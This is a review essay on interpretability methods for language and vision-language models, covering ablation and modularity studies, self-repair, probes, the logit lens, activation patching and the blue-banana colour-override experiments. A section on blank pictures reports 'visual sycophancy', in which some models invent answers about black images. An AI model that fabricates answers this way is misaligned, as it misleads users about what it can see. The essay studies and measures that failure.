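Choosing a control is harder for social inference. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) located units for theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe and want) in 20 models. Removing them generally impaired performance on pragmatic tasks, which require working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. The paper concludes that the two abilities share units to a non-trivial degree. But its control was removing the least active units, and removing more active units may disturb a network more, regardless of what the units do. *Evaluating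 Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) is better designed in this respect because it uses both random and minimally active units as baselines.

A larger study found much clearer separation. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each question has a twin with a small change that reverses the right answer, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". To estimate each neuron's importance without a separate run for every neuron, they used the approximation

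$$\text{effect}_i \approx \big(a_i(x') - a_i(x)\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i},$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, $x$ and $x'$ are the twins, and $m$ is the difference between the logits of the two answers. They took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, gave them their values from the twin question, and measured accuracy on every other task.

| Neurons replaced | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
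|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The cross-domain column is a better control than random neurons, because the neurons removed in it matter a great deal to some task. The published averages are 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% across domains. The within-domain average mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and supplies 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. Several of these pairs are nearly the same task, such as subtraction in digits and subtraction in words. Weighting the four domains equally gives about 19% and 2.4%, still a ratio of about eight.

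Swapping values between twin prompts can only reveal neurons that respond to the difference between them. "86 + 15" and "86 + 16" have the same grammar, so a neuron that parses grammar should have nearly the same value on both. Swapping that value does almost nothing, even if the model couldn't do the sum without the neuron. The method may therefore partly explain why reasoning is spared when language neurons are damaged. Han and colleagues report similar results with mean and zero ablation, which don't have this limitation, and this makes the separation between language and reasoning more convincing.

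It also makes their account of processing order less convincing. They found language neurons from the early layers onward and the other three kinds mostly in the middle and late layers, and they suggest that the model first parses the text and then reasons about the result. If reasoning depended on that parse, removing the parsing neurons should have damaged reasoning too, but it hardly did. The neurons that matter for one grammar task may be too few or too specialised for their removal to stop the model from understanding an arithmetic problem, but in that case removing them isn't evidence about a parsing stage.

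Hanna and colleagues had found more mixed results with circuits. They tested five models on five formal tasks, which concern grammar and word forms, and five functional tasks, which involve reasoning or knowledge. The circuits for formal and functional tasks overlapped little, but so did the circuits for different formal tasks, so there was no single language circuit. They did find a division when they tested one task's circuit on another task, because circuits for formal tasks did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones.

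These two findings are compatible if models contain redundant paths. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit may select different paths for two tasks even though either path would work for both. The greater overlap in Han and colleagues' results may also be partly due to their choice of tasks, since five of their eight language tasks test some form of agreement, such as "the key is" and "the keys are".

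### Neurons or directions

All of these studies remove individual neurons or components. If a network spreads two computations over the same neurons, no such lesion can separate them, even if they occupy different directions in activation space. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, set out to find such directions. They multiply a layer's activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ by a matrix $Q$ and divide the result into blocks,

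$$Q\mathbf{h} = [\mathbf{z}_A,\ \mathbf{z}_B,\ \mathbf{z}_{\text{res}}],$$

where $\mathbf{z}_A$ should serve task A, $\mathbf{z}_B$ task B, and $\mathbf{z}_{\text{res}}$ holds the remainder. To lesion task A, they set $\mathbf{z}_A$ to zero and convert the vector back with $Q^{-1}$.

There are three levels of modularity, depending on what kind of matrix $Q$ can be. A permutation matrix only sorts neurons into groups, so success means that different neurons serve the two tasks. An orthogonal matrix can also rotate the space, and an invertible matrix can also stretch and shear it, within a limit. Each level includes the one before, because every permutation matrix is orthogonal and every orthogonal matrix is invertible.

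Saha and colleagues score a lesion pair with a double-dissociation index:

$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(0,\ \min(t_1, t_2) - \max(u_1, u_2)\big).$$

Here $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the accuracy losses that the two lesions cause on their intended tasks, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the collateral losses on the other task. The index is strict because it uses the smaller intended loss and the larger collateral loss.

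One of their experiments used small recurrent networks, which process an input over many time steps. These networks see noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a cue tells them which to report. The intact networks got 87.2% right on both. Removing the motion subspace cut accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour, while removing the colour subspace cut it to 84.6% on motion and 55.8% on colour. So

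$$\text{DDI} = \min(0.364,\ 0.314) - \max(0.036,\ 0.026) = 0.278.$$

Each question has two possible answers, so a lesion that reduced the network to guessing would lower the score by only 0.372. The drop of 0.278 is about three quarters of that, which makes it larger than it looks on a scale from 0 to 1.

The main experiment used 256-unit networks trained on 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues tried to separate "Anti", in which the network responds in the opposite direction to a stimulus, from "DM1", in which it indicates the stronger of two stimuli. They compared two activation functions, which turn a unit's summed input into its output. Softplus always gives a positive number, while tanh gives one between −1 and 1.

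| Activation function | DDI by unit | DDI, orthogonal | DDI, invertible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, a lesion study of units would have revealed no double dissociation. Sorting the units with a trained permutation instead of a simple ranking raised the index only to 0.08, but a rotation revealed a clear double dissociation.

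A search trained to find two separable subspaces might produce the separation itself, and this procedure does favour good results. During training, Saha and colleagues kept whichever version of $Q$ had the largest intended losses. This rule ignores collateral damage, which is how the softplus result for invertible matrices can be slightly below the orthogonal one even though the search started from the orthogonal solution. The figures of 0.70 and 0.47 are also the best across all the subspace sizes and distortion limits they tried. They measured the final losses on fresh trials, which guards against fitting noise in the training trials but not against choosing the best of many settings.

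The larger worry is that the method would separate any two tasks, and the controls address it fairly well. On the motion and colour task, learned matrices had an average index of 0.261 across ten networks. Random matrices with the same amount of stretching averaged 0.0009, and matrices trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010. Task pairs that share a computation were also hard to separate. When one task was DM1 and the other was DM1 with a delay or a distracting second input, the index was at most 0.052, even with the best setting.

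The double dissociation may show that the network represents two separate variables, but give little evidence about whether separate mechanisms process them. A network that must report either motion or colour has to represent both, and if it represents them in two different directions, some invertible matrix will put them in different blocks. The failed pairs don't help to decide whether the mechanisms are separate, because the two tasks in each pair depend largely on the same variable. In Plaut's reading network, the sites also had different functions, but not the ones that the experimenter's categories suggested.

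The same networks also show why the lesion is worth doing. For each variable, Saha and colleagues found the single direction that best predicted it from the activations. These directions explained about 77% of the variance in motion and 76% in colour, but removing any one of them changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The networks evidently didn't depend on the directions from which the variables were easiest to read.

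The evidence for pretrained vision and language models is weaker. The abstract describes dissociations under "subspace ablation" in these models too, but Saha and colleagues mainly tested which images or sentences lay close together in each subspace. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, an image's neighbours in the style subspace shared its artistic style 16 times as often as its neighbours in the content subspace. The corresponding ratio for content was 5.3. Sorting neurons gave ratios near 1, as did training on random labels. In Pythia 410M, a small language model, searching the meaning subspace found a sentence's grammatical match only about 6% as often as searching the grammar subspace.

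These results show that the activations contain the information and that a linear map can separate it, but not that the model would lose its ability to handle style if someone removed the style subspace. Saha and colleagues name such behavioural tests as the next step. Some of the learned matrices also amplified certain directions about 10,000 times as much as others, so the neighbours could depend on differences that are tiny in the original activations and might have no influence on the model's output.

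### When the rest of the network compensates

Ablation can make damage look more specific than it is, and it can also miss a component that matters. Neuropsychologists assumed that the parts of the brain spared by a lesion keep working as before. An ablated network keeps its weights, but every later layer receives a different residual stream, so its activations can change. A later attention head that contributed little while an earlier one was present may add the same information once the earlier one is removed. Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect.

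Suppose a component adds $\delta$ to the right answer's logit, and later layers make up a share $r$ of the loss when it is missing. The researcher then measures

$$\text{loss} = (1 - r)\,\delta.$$

With $\delta = 4$ and $r = 0.75$ the loss is 1, the same as for a minor component with $\delta = 1$ and no compensation. To tell these cases apart, the researcher can repeat the ablation with the later components held at their original values, so that they can't respond. A loss that is large in this test but small in the ordinary ablation indicates self-repair. If two components both do the job all along, removing either one alone would produce a small loss in both tests, so the researcher would have to remove them together to detect the redundancy.

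Some compensation requires no backup component, because the output layer rescales the residual stream before it computes the logits. For example, if the rescaling divides the final vector by its length, a vector with 4 units in the direction of the right answer and 3 in a perpendicular direction is divided by 5, which leaves 4/5 = 0.80 in the answer's direction. Removing a component that supplied 2 of the 4 units would reduce this to 0.40 if the divisor stayed at 5. But the shorter vector has length 3.61, so the value is 0.55, and the rescaling has restored nearly two fifths of the loss.

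Self-repair is easy to invoke without testing for it. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) reports that removing random attention and MLP units consistently lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and attributes this to self-repair. That may be right, but the result is just as likely if most units have little to do with the task. The same study found that random damage to the hidden states did more harm in late layers. Self-repair could explain this, since fewer layers remain to make up the loss, but so could the fact that late hidden states hold more of the finished answer.

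Compensation also complicates the older evidence from deleting whole layers. Deleting a layer is a zero ablation of everything it adds to the residual stream. The four stages of inference that Lad and colleagues proposed rest partly on such deletions. A middle layer whose deletion does little harm might contribute little, might duplicate its neighbours' work, or might do something important that later layers can replace. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, so the layers do seem to contribute something. But single deletions that do little harm across a region don't reveal a boundary between stages, and the catastrophic effect of changing the first layer shows only that the other layers need it and can't replace it.

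In Han and colleagues' much larger models, the language neurons start in earlier layers than the others, which fits the four-stage picture. Formal, physical and social reasoning don't fit it, because they use largely different neurons within the same range of layers. Deleting one of those layers would damage all three kinds of reasoning, so a researcher who deleted only whole layers would conclude that they share a stage.

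### A missing component as a lesion

*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) compares a vision-language model with 88 people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The aim was to learn what a lesion would show without removing any part of the model. On a standard account, a speaker names a picture in two stages, first selecting a word by its meaning and then assembling its sounds. A fault in the first stage can turn "cat" into "dog", and a fault in the second can turn it into "mat".

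The model, LLaVA 1.6 with 13 billion parameters, produces text tokens and has no component for assembling sounds. Yang and colleagues treat this absence as equivalent to a controlled lesion, with the advantage of being exact. They predicted that a damaged model would make errors of meaning on the same pictures as the patients, but no errors of sound.

To damage the model, they chose a share of the units in one layer and multiplied the associated weights by random noise,

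$$w' = w\,\big(1 + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma)\big).$$

They varied the layer, the share of units and the noise level, and repeated everything with 50 random seeds, which gave about 37 million naming attempts. For each type of response, they then computed the rank correlation between the patients and the model across 175 pictures.

| Response | Correlation with patients | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 | match |
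| Error of meaning ("dog" for "cat") | 0.32 | match |
| Error of both meaning and sound | 0.41 | match |
| Unrelated word | 0.44 | match |
| Made-up word that sounds like the target | 0.35 | open |
| No response | 0.42 | open |
| Real word that sounds like the target ("mat" for "cat") | 0.11 | no match |
| Made-up word unlike the target | 0.08 | no match |

All six clear predictions were correct, and the matches appeared in all 50 seeds. The study also rightly compares individual pictures, since a model could reproduce a patient's overall proportions of errors while failing on different pictures from the patient.

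The study's main weakness is its comparison with a lesion. A lesion study compares a damaged system with its undamaged self, or at least with healthy systems of the same kind. There is no version of LLaVA with a stage for sounds, so the study compares a transformer with people, who differ from it in many other ways. Any of these differences could explain why the two types of error don't match.

The architecture also doesn't establish that the function is missing. LLaVA has no built-in stage for selecting words by meaning either, and Yang and colleagues accept that training produced one. Rhymes, puns and misspellings in text provide a good deal of evidence about sound, so training might also have produced some knowledge of which words sound alike. Yang and colleagues show that words with similar tokens don't tend to sound similar. This means the model can't rely on token similarity to tell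 which words sound alike, but it is little evidence about what the 40 layers have learned. If a stage is defined by its function, researchers have to test for its absence in the same way as for its presence.

The failures to match are also less certain than they look. With noise in layer 19 alone, the correlation for real words that sound like the target reached 0.27, which is clearly above zero for 175 pictures, even after correcting for the 40 layers examined. Elsewhere, the paper treats correlations of 0.21 to 0.27 for correct responses in four smaller models as alignment. The 95% intervals for errors of meaning (0.17 to 0.46) and for real words that sound like the target (−0.04 to 0.26) also overlap, so the evidence that the two correlations differ is much weaker than the evidence that the correlation for errors of meaning differs from zero.

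The matches may also occur because the same pictures are hard for both the patients and the model, which fail on them through different mechanisms. Yang and colleagues give this explanation for made-up words that sound like the target, which matched even though they are errors of sound by definition. It could equally explain the matches for errors of meaning, which would then be no evidence of a shared stage. Patients and model did generally fail in different ways. Excluding cases of no response, the patients' most common error on a picture was never the model's most common error.

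Yang and colleagues suggest supplying the missing comparison by giving a vision-language model a component trained on speech. If the model's sound errors then began to occur on the same pictures as the patients' errors, removing that component would be a lesion in the ordinary sense.

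## Reading and swapping activations

Ablation can show which parts of a network a task depends on. The blue banana, however, raises the question of whether the network represented the blue in the particular run where the model answered "yellow" and, if so, why that didn't change the answer. Researchers have tried to find out by reading the activations in such runs and by replacing them with activations from other runs.

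### Three procedures

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on many labelled pictures and records the activation vector $h$ at one layer. The researcher then fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

is high for pictures with some property, such as a blue object, and low for the rest. The test is whether this works on new pictures. If it does, the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can recover, though the network itself may never compute that sum. One control is to train the same probe on random labels. When Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, did this, average accuracy stayed at about 48%, while probes for whether the picture was blank reached at least 99% at the best layer. This shows that the probe can't separate just any two groups. It doesn't show which feature of the pictures the probe relies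 on.

The logit lens needs no training. It gives each token $t$ a score at layer $\ell$,

$$\text{score}_\ell(t) = W_U[t]\cdot \text{LN}(h_\ell),$$

where $W_U[t]$ is the token's row in the output matrix. If "blue" scores higher than "yellow" at layer 20, the network favours "blue" at that depth. This is a comparison of two tokens, and both may rank far below the word that the model is about to produce.

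Activation patching supports the claim that the output depends on a particular state. How much a patch reveals depends on which positions the researcher overwrites with activations from the other run (the donor). Later layers receive only the residual stream, so if the patch covers every position at one layer, the rest of the computation must match the donor's, and so must the first word of the output. The first word must also match if the patch covers only the last position at the final layer, because the output layer uses nothing else to produce it. Neither patch reveals anything about how the network works. The informative patches cover only some of the positions, at a layer before the final one.

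### The blue-banana experiments

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours and 727 pictures of two objects with their usual relative sizes reversed. They tested seven smaller models and three larger versions, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

They applied the logit lens at the last position of the prompt and took the highest score among six written forms of "blue", such as "Blue" and "BLUE". They did the same for "yellow". The crossover is the first layer where the picture's colour overtakes the usual one and stays ahead at the next layer. A run counts as a success if the picture's colour leads at the final layer.

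To measure how strongly a model encoded the colour, they ran it on the recoloured picture and on the ordinary one, and took the distance between the two activation vectors,

$$\lVert h_{\text{recoloured}} - h_{\text{ordinary}} \rVert,$$

three quarters of the way to the crossover. For the patching test, they used 100 colour pictures per model and copied activations from the run on the ordinary picture into the run on the recoloured one. A flip is a change from the picture's colour to the usual colour.

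| Model | Picture's colour wins | Crossover depth | Distance, successes | Distance, failures | Flips, all positions | Flips, image tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus | 91% | 36% | 178.8 | 176.9 | 82% | 83% |
| LLaVA-Next | 82% | 40% | 3.8 | 3.8 | 60% | 58% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 91% | 42% | 32.0 | 26.8 | 78% | 77% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 96% | 60% | 53.0 | 53.2 | 68% | 67% |
| Qwen2-VL | 75% | 71% | 31.0 | 30.5 | 82% | 57% |
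| BLIP-2 | 92% | 62% | 27.5 | 25.2 | not run | not run |
| InternVL2 | 58% | 66% | 44.0 | 45.8 | 63% | 51% |
| InternVL2-26B | 87% | 37% | 102.2 | 102.8 | 72% | 72% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 91% | 52% | 26.6 | 32.9 | 73% | 73% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 96% | 57% | 145.6 | 151.9 | 84% | 84% |

Patching only the last position flipped 0 to 1% of answers, and patching only the text positions flipped 0 to 2%.

Probes on the seven smaller models reached an AUC above 0.86 a tenth of the way through the network and at least 0.987 halfway. At the earlier depth, the probes' average confidence differed by no more than 0.022 between successes and failures. Across these seven models, the success rate had a rank correlation of 0.847 with the gap between the two colours' final logits, but only 0.198 with the distance. In the pooled set of all 3,451 model-picture pairs, the distance predicted which answers would succeed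 only slightly better than chance (an AUC of 0.528, where 0.5 is chance).

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the failures are overrides, which they call failures of arbitration.

### Whether the failures are overrides

The contrast between 0.847 and 0.198 is the weakest part of the case. A run counts as a success when the picture's colour has the higher final logit, and the logit gap is the margin of that same comparison. Success and the logit gap are therefore correlated almost by definition, as a team's win rate is with its average margin of victory.

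The low correlation for distance has a different problem, because raw distances aren't comparable between models. DeepSeek-Janus has a distance nearly fifty times that of LLaVA-Next. If everything a network writes to its residual stream were ten times as large, the distance would be too, but the answers would stay essentially the same because each layer rescales the vector before reading it. The sample is also very small. With only seven models, an approximate 95% interval around the correlation of 0.198 runs from −0.65 to 0.83.

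Comparing successes and failures within a model avoids the problem of scale. For six of the ten models, the two groups don't differ reliably. In three of the others, the distance is larger in failures, with p-values from 0.017 to 0.049. In LLaVA-v1.5, it is about 16% smaller in failures (p = 0.002). Only the LLaVA-v1.5 result would remain significant after a standard correction for ten tests, and it suggests weaker encoding in failures. I wouldn't rely on it heavily, because it is based on only 33 failures and the difference goes the other way in the 13-billion-parameter version of the model. But it is still an exception to the claim that encoding is equally strong in both groups.

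A large distance shows only that the network responds differently to the two pictures. It might have registered that something is odd about this banana without registering that it is blue. The probes are a better test, but Nooralahzadeh and colleagues write in their limitations section that checking whether the activations hold the colour itself, and not something correlated with it, would require probes trained on specific attribute labels.

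The labels of success and failure are also doubtful for some models. By the logit comparison, InternVL2 failed on 212 of the 493 pictures, but its accuracy before steering was 83.6% in the steering experiment, which used 293 of the same pictures. If that rate holds for the full set, roughly 130 of the 212 supposed failures were correct answers. The logit comparison probably mislabels them because replies often begin with another word, such as "The". At the final layer of InternVL2 and LLaVA-Next, the picture's colour ranked between 69th and 559th among all tokens, so the comparison was between two words that the model was usually not about to produce. This mislabelling would help explain why InternVL2 encodes the colour about equally well in both groups.

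The 60 to 84% figure from patching can't show that a decision happens at the crossover layer, even though patching looks like the strongest evidence because it is an intervention. A patch over all positions replaces the blue banana with a yellow one for every later layer, so the model answers "yellow". Patching every position at any other layer should give the same first word. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also stress that no patch changed an answer from the usual colour to the picture's colour, but the donor was an ordinary picture, so the patch had no blue to supply.

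In most of the models, patching the image tokens alone had almost the full effect, so at the patched layer the answer still depended on colour information at the image tokens. In Qwen2-VL and InternVL2 it had 70% and 81% of the full effect, which suggests that some of the colour information had already moved to text positions. Patching the last position had no effect because later layers could still read the blue from the image tokens. In the three models shown as examples, the patch was about two layers before the average crossover. Patching the last position at successively later layers would eventually start to flip answers, and the layer where it did so would show when the colour information arrives there. None of these patches reveals a separate arbitration stage, because they start from runs in which the models mostly answered with the picture's colour.

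A robustness check in the same study provides better evidence for a late failure. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues asked three of the smaller models about 100 pictures each in eight wordings, such as "Describe the color of the banana in the image." The same colour won under every wording for 81.7% of the pictures, and the winner changed at least once for the other 18.3%. If the picture comes before the question, as it does in most current models, the activations at the image tokens are identical for all eight wordings. In that case, the encoding of the 18.3% was good enough for the picture's colour to win under one wording, and the failure under another wording happened later. Some of the changes may only mean that a different wording led to a different first word in the answer. The check also doesn't show where the failure happened for pictures on which the usual colour won under every wording.

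The attempted repair doesn't show whether the signal for an unusual colour was too weak or stored knowledge was too strong, because strengthening that signal should help in either case. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried two methods. The simpler one added the average difference in activations between recoloured and ordinary pictures to the activations at every position. The other adjusted 100 features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. At the best of five layers, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points. The largest gain came from correcting 14 of InternVL2's roughly 48 errors while spoiling 3 correct answers.

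The size questions add little. When the wording changed from "Which is bigger?" to "Which is smaller?", the results agreed with the original ones only 48 to 54% of the time, about chance. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suspect the models were partly matching keywords.

The study gives good evidence that information about the edit usually reaches the language model, but weaker evidence that stored knowledge then overrides it. Lietzow and colleagues' removal of attention heads is more direct evidence for an override, because it changed answers based on stored knowledge into answers based on the picture.

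### Ordinary photographs

Recoloured bananas are artificial, so it matters whether the same thing happens with normal pictures. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 natural photographs.

Their probe applies a logit lens to the image tokens that cover the object. For a red traffic light, it computes the share of competing colours that rank below "red" at each of these tokens, then combines these shares into one score per layer. A logistic regression takes the scores from all the layers as input. A second probe checks whether the model has located the object. The two probes together reached an AUC of 0.95 on LLaVA and 0.91 on Qwen.

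Both probes found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since a probe can be wrong, Veikherman and colleagues also derive a lower bound. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors in which the evidence was encoded, and let $q$ be the chance that the probe finds nothing when nothing is there. The probe must then find nothing in at least $(1-\mu)\,q$ of the errors. Nobody can observe $q$ directly, so they added noise to the object and assumed that $q$ is at least as high as the rate $q_{\text{noise}}$ at which the probe finds nothing in the noisy picture. This gives

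$$\mu \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{P(\text{probe finds nothing})}{q_{\text{noise}}}.$$

For LLaVA, the probe found nothing in 15.6% of errors. The published bound implies that $q_{\text{noise}}$ was about 69%, so $\mu \ge 1 - 0.156/0.69 \approx 77.5\%$. For Qwen, the bound is 61.0%.

I would question the assumption about noise. In ordinary photographs, most objects have their usual colours. If the network recognises a banana, "yellow" may rank highly at its image tokens even if the network never registered the colour in this picture. Noise over the banana hides what the object is as well as its colour, so it would lower the probe's score whether or not the network had registered the colour. The probe could then find "evidence" more often in clear pictures with no colour encoded than in noisy ones, which would break the assumption. Recoloured pictures avoid this problem because the object's colour in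 the picture differs from its usual one.

Veikherman and colleagues also tested whether their diagnosis predicts which errors can be corrected. They increased attention from text tokens to the object's image tokens, which corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others. This difference is some reassurance that the probes detect something the model can use. Still, about three quarters of the errors attributed to unused evidence remained even with the added attention.

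A result in *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) seems to undermine all such readings. Three models answered yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. In 68 to 91% of their errors, the logit lens at the last position ranked the right answer first in at least one middle layer. But copying activations from another run into the failed one corrected at most 1 answer in 50 at any layer and position, and Zhang concludes that the mid-layer signal has no causal role.

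Both halves of this result have simpler explanations. The middle layers favoured "yes" in 95 to 100% of cases where a model wrongly said "no", but favoured "no" in less than 5% of cases where it wrongly said "yes". The counts fit this pattern well for LLaVA and less well for the other two models. Middle layers that lean towards "yes" whatever the picture shows would produce these figures, and the lens would then appear to find the right answer whenever that answer was "yes". Zhang also added LLaVA's layer-12 scores to its final ones. This corrected 122 of the 142 errors classed as encoded but disconnected, all of them wrong "no" answers, and none of the 51 wrong "yes" answers, as a general push towards "yes" would.

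For the patching, Zhang used only donor runs whose correct answer differed from that of the failed run, to rule out cases where the patch just carries over the donor's answer. On a yes-or-no question, if the model wrongly said "no", the donor is therefore a run in which the model correctly said "no". Copying activations from it should push the model towards "no", but Zhang counted only a change to "yes" as a success. The patches would almost always fail, whether or not the network uses the mid-layer signal.

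Patching one attention head in InternVL3 did flip 26% of answers, and 32% in a second sample. In that second sample, replacing the head's output with random noise of the same size flipped 14%, and replacing it with zeros flipped 10%, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the head at all, as in an ablation. Even with suitable donors, the null result wouldn't contradict the flips from patching all the image tokens, because it covers only the first token, the last image token and the last text token.

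### Blank pictures

Hong and Quan divide the process into perception, dependence on the picture, and alignment (what the model finally says). They replace the picture with a black one and compute three scores for each question. With $S(a)$ as the average log-probability per token of a sentence $a$, and $\mathcal{A}$ as a fixed set of sentences such as "The image is completely black", the scores are

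$$\text{LAD} = \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\big[S(a\mid\text{black}) - S(a\mid\text{real})\big],$$

$$\text{VNS} = D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{real}}\,\|\,P_{\text{black}}\big),$$

$$\text{CS} = S(\text{reply}\mid\text{black}) - S(a_{\text{best}}\mid\text{black}).$$

The first score (latent anomaly detection) measures how much more likely such a sentence becomes when the picture is black. The second (visual necessity score) measures how far the model's word probabilities move, averaged over the 30% of positions where they move most. The third (competition score) compares the model's actual reply with the sentence $a_{\text{best}}$ that gained the most. The threshold for the first score is 1.5, so a sentence must become about 4.5 times as likely per token. The threshold for the second is 1.0.

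Nine open models answered 1,000 questions each, and every one of the 9,000 cases falls into one of four types:

| Type | LAD | VNS | Reply to the black picture | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual Blindness | low | any | any | 5.6% |
| Language Shortcut | high | low | any | 18.6% |
| Visual Sycophancy | high | high | gives an answer | 28.1% |
| Robust Refusal | high | high | refuses, or reports a blank picture | 47.8% |

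Earlier versions of the paper put Visual Sycophancy at 75.9% and Robust Refusal at zero. Hong and Quan had classed a case as sycophancy whenever the third score was positive. But the model generated the reply, so it nearly always gives that reply a higher probability than a fixed sentence, even when the reply is a refusal. The score was positive in 6,827 of the 6,828 cases that reached this test. Qwen3-VL-32B had invented an answer for only 1.1% of the black pictures, yet 98.9% of its cases counted as sycophancy. Hong and Quan withdrew the claim and now classify the last two types by reading the reply. This is the same kind of error as the 0.847 correlation, where the definition of the quantity nearly guarantees the result.

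Models differ greatly under the corrected test. Pixtral-12B invented an answer in 71.8% of cases, despite high scores on the first two measures. Sycophancy was more common in the larger model in two families, at 40.1% versus 25.5% in Qwen2.5-VL and 48.0% versus 34.3% in Llama 3.2, but it was below 4% in both Qwen3-VL models.

The first score cannot show that a model is blind to a picture, although the name "Perceptual Blindness" suggests this. The score depends on what the model is inclined to write, and a model may register a black picture without mentioning it. Molmo2-4B accounts for 86% of the cases of this type, but a probe on its activations separates black pictures from real ones almost perfectly. Human annotators compared the replies to the two pictures and judged that the answer had changed or disappeared in 65% of the Perceptual Blindness cases. In one of them, the picture evidently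 affected Pixtral's reply, since it described a suitcase full of clothes when shown the real picture and a bag for holding lunch when shown the black one.

A black picture also contains no colour to encode or override, so the scheme can't classify the blue banana. Such a picture tests whether a model reports that the evidence is missing. Hong and Quan claim only that the activations register the blank picture, not that they contain the answer to the question.

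### Colour and counting

Ding and colleagues' box-drawing results seem to support the opposite conclusion from the banana study. One Qwen model drew the right number of boxes only 28.6% of the time on edited pictures, such as animals with an extra leg. This looks like a failure to see.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how perception was measured. Probes tend to make it look better than it is because they can find information that the model has no means of expressing. Boxes tend to make it look worse, since a wrong box can hide information that the model does use, as InternVL's results on small objects showed.

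But colour and counting may also fail at different stages. Any image token that covers part of the banana can carry its colour, so the model needs only one of them. No single token shows that an animal has five legs, so the network has to tell the legs apart and combine them into a number. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) studies the internal position markers that vision-language models use to tie features to objects. It finds that models make more mistakes about which feature belongs to which object when the objects share features. The legs of one animal share nearly all their features. If counting relies on similar markers, the network could encode each patch of the picture well and still have no correct count for stored knowledge to override.

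Stored knowledge must play some part in counting too, since the usual wrong answer was the familiar number of legs. But every model usually gave the colour shown in the picture, whereas Qwen got only 4.2% of the edited animals right. I suspect the two sets of results are compatible, and that "models see well but don't use what they see" describes colour better than counting. A fair comparison would require training a probe to read the number of legs from the image tokens and testing it on the same edited pictures that the model draws boxes for.

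### Patches along a chosen direction

The patches so far replaced whole activation vectors. Researchers often want to be more precise and replace only the part of the vector that lies along one direction $v$, leaving the rest alone. If $v$ has length 1, the patched vector is

$$h' = h + \big[v\cdot(h_{\text{donor}} - h)\big]\,v.$$

Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that such a patch can create an illusion. Here is a small invented case. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 for a blue object and −1 for a yellow one, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0 in normal runs, but later layers would answer "blue" if it ever rose to 1. A researcher copies from a blue run, (1, 0), into a yellow run, (−1, 0), along the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$:

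$$h' = (-1,0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0,1).$$

The second coordinate is now 1 and the model answers "blue". The patch took information from a coordinate that has no effect and switched on a path that normal runs never use. The result could wrongly suggest that the network stores colour along $v$ and uses it. Copying the whole vector would have given (1, 0) and left the answer unchanged, so comparing the two patches reveals the error in this case.

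Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) show in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, so researchers searching for illusions may reject good explanations. They also argue that the illusions found in practice are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches, although they credit the examples with advancing the field.

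The dispute doesn't affect the blue-banana patches, which replaced whole vectors. It matters more for distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the answer, because nothing in that objective rules out a dormant path. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper on whether mechanistic explanations are unique, identifies two further weaknesses in this approach. Researchers can usually test a proposed match only on a sample of inputs, and the standard score assumes that different variables occupy separate activations, which may not be true of real networks.

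### Where to read and where to edit

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that using patching to trace a fact to certain layers of a language model was almost no help in choosing which layer to edit to change that fact. They could change a fact by editing layers other than the ones where tracing had located it.

One reply is that tracing tests which states carry the fact in the unedited network, whereas an edit only has to make the new answer reach the output, which it can do from an earlier layer or along a different path. On this view, the mismatch is no reason to distrust tracing, but a successful edit is poor evidence of where the network had kept the fact. This would also explain why steering worked much better near InternVL2's input than at the crossover, where later layers had less opportunity to act on the change.

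## Words a model cannot repeat or produce

Nobody knows for certain why a model called the blue banana yellow, so we can't check a diagnosis against a known answer. Some odd failures with single words make better test cases, because part of their cause is visible in the network's weights.

### Tokens that GPT-3 could not repeat

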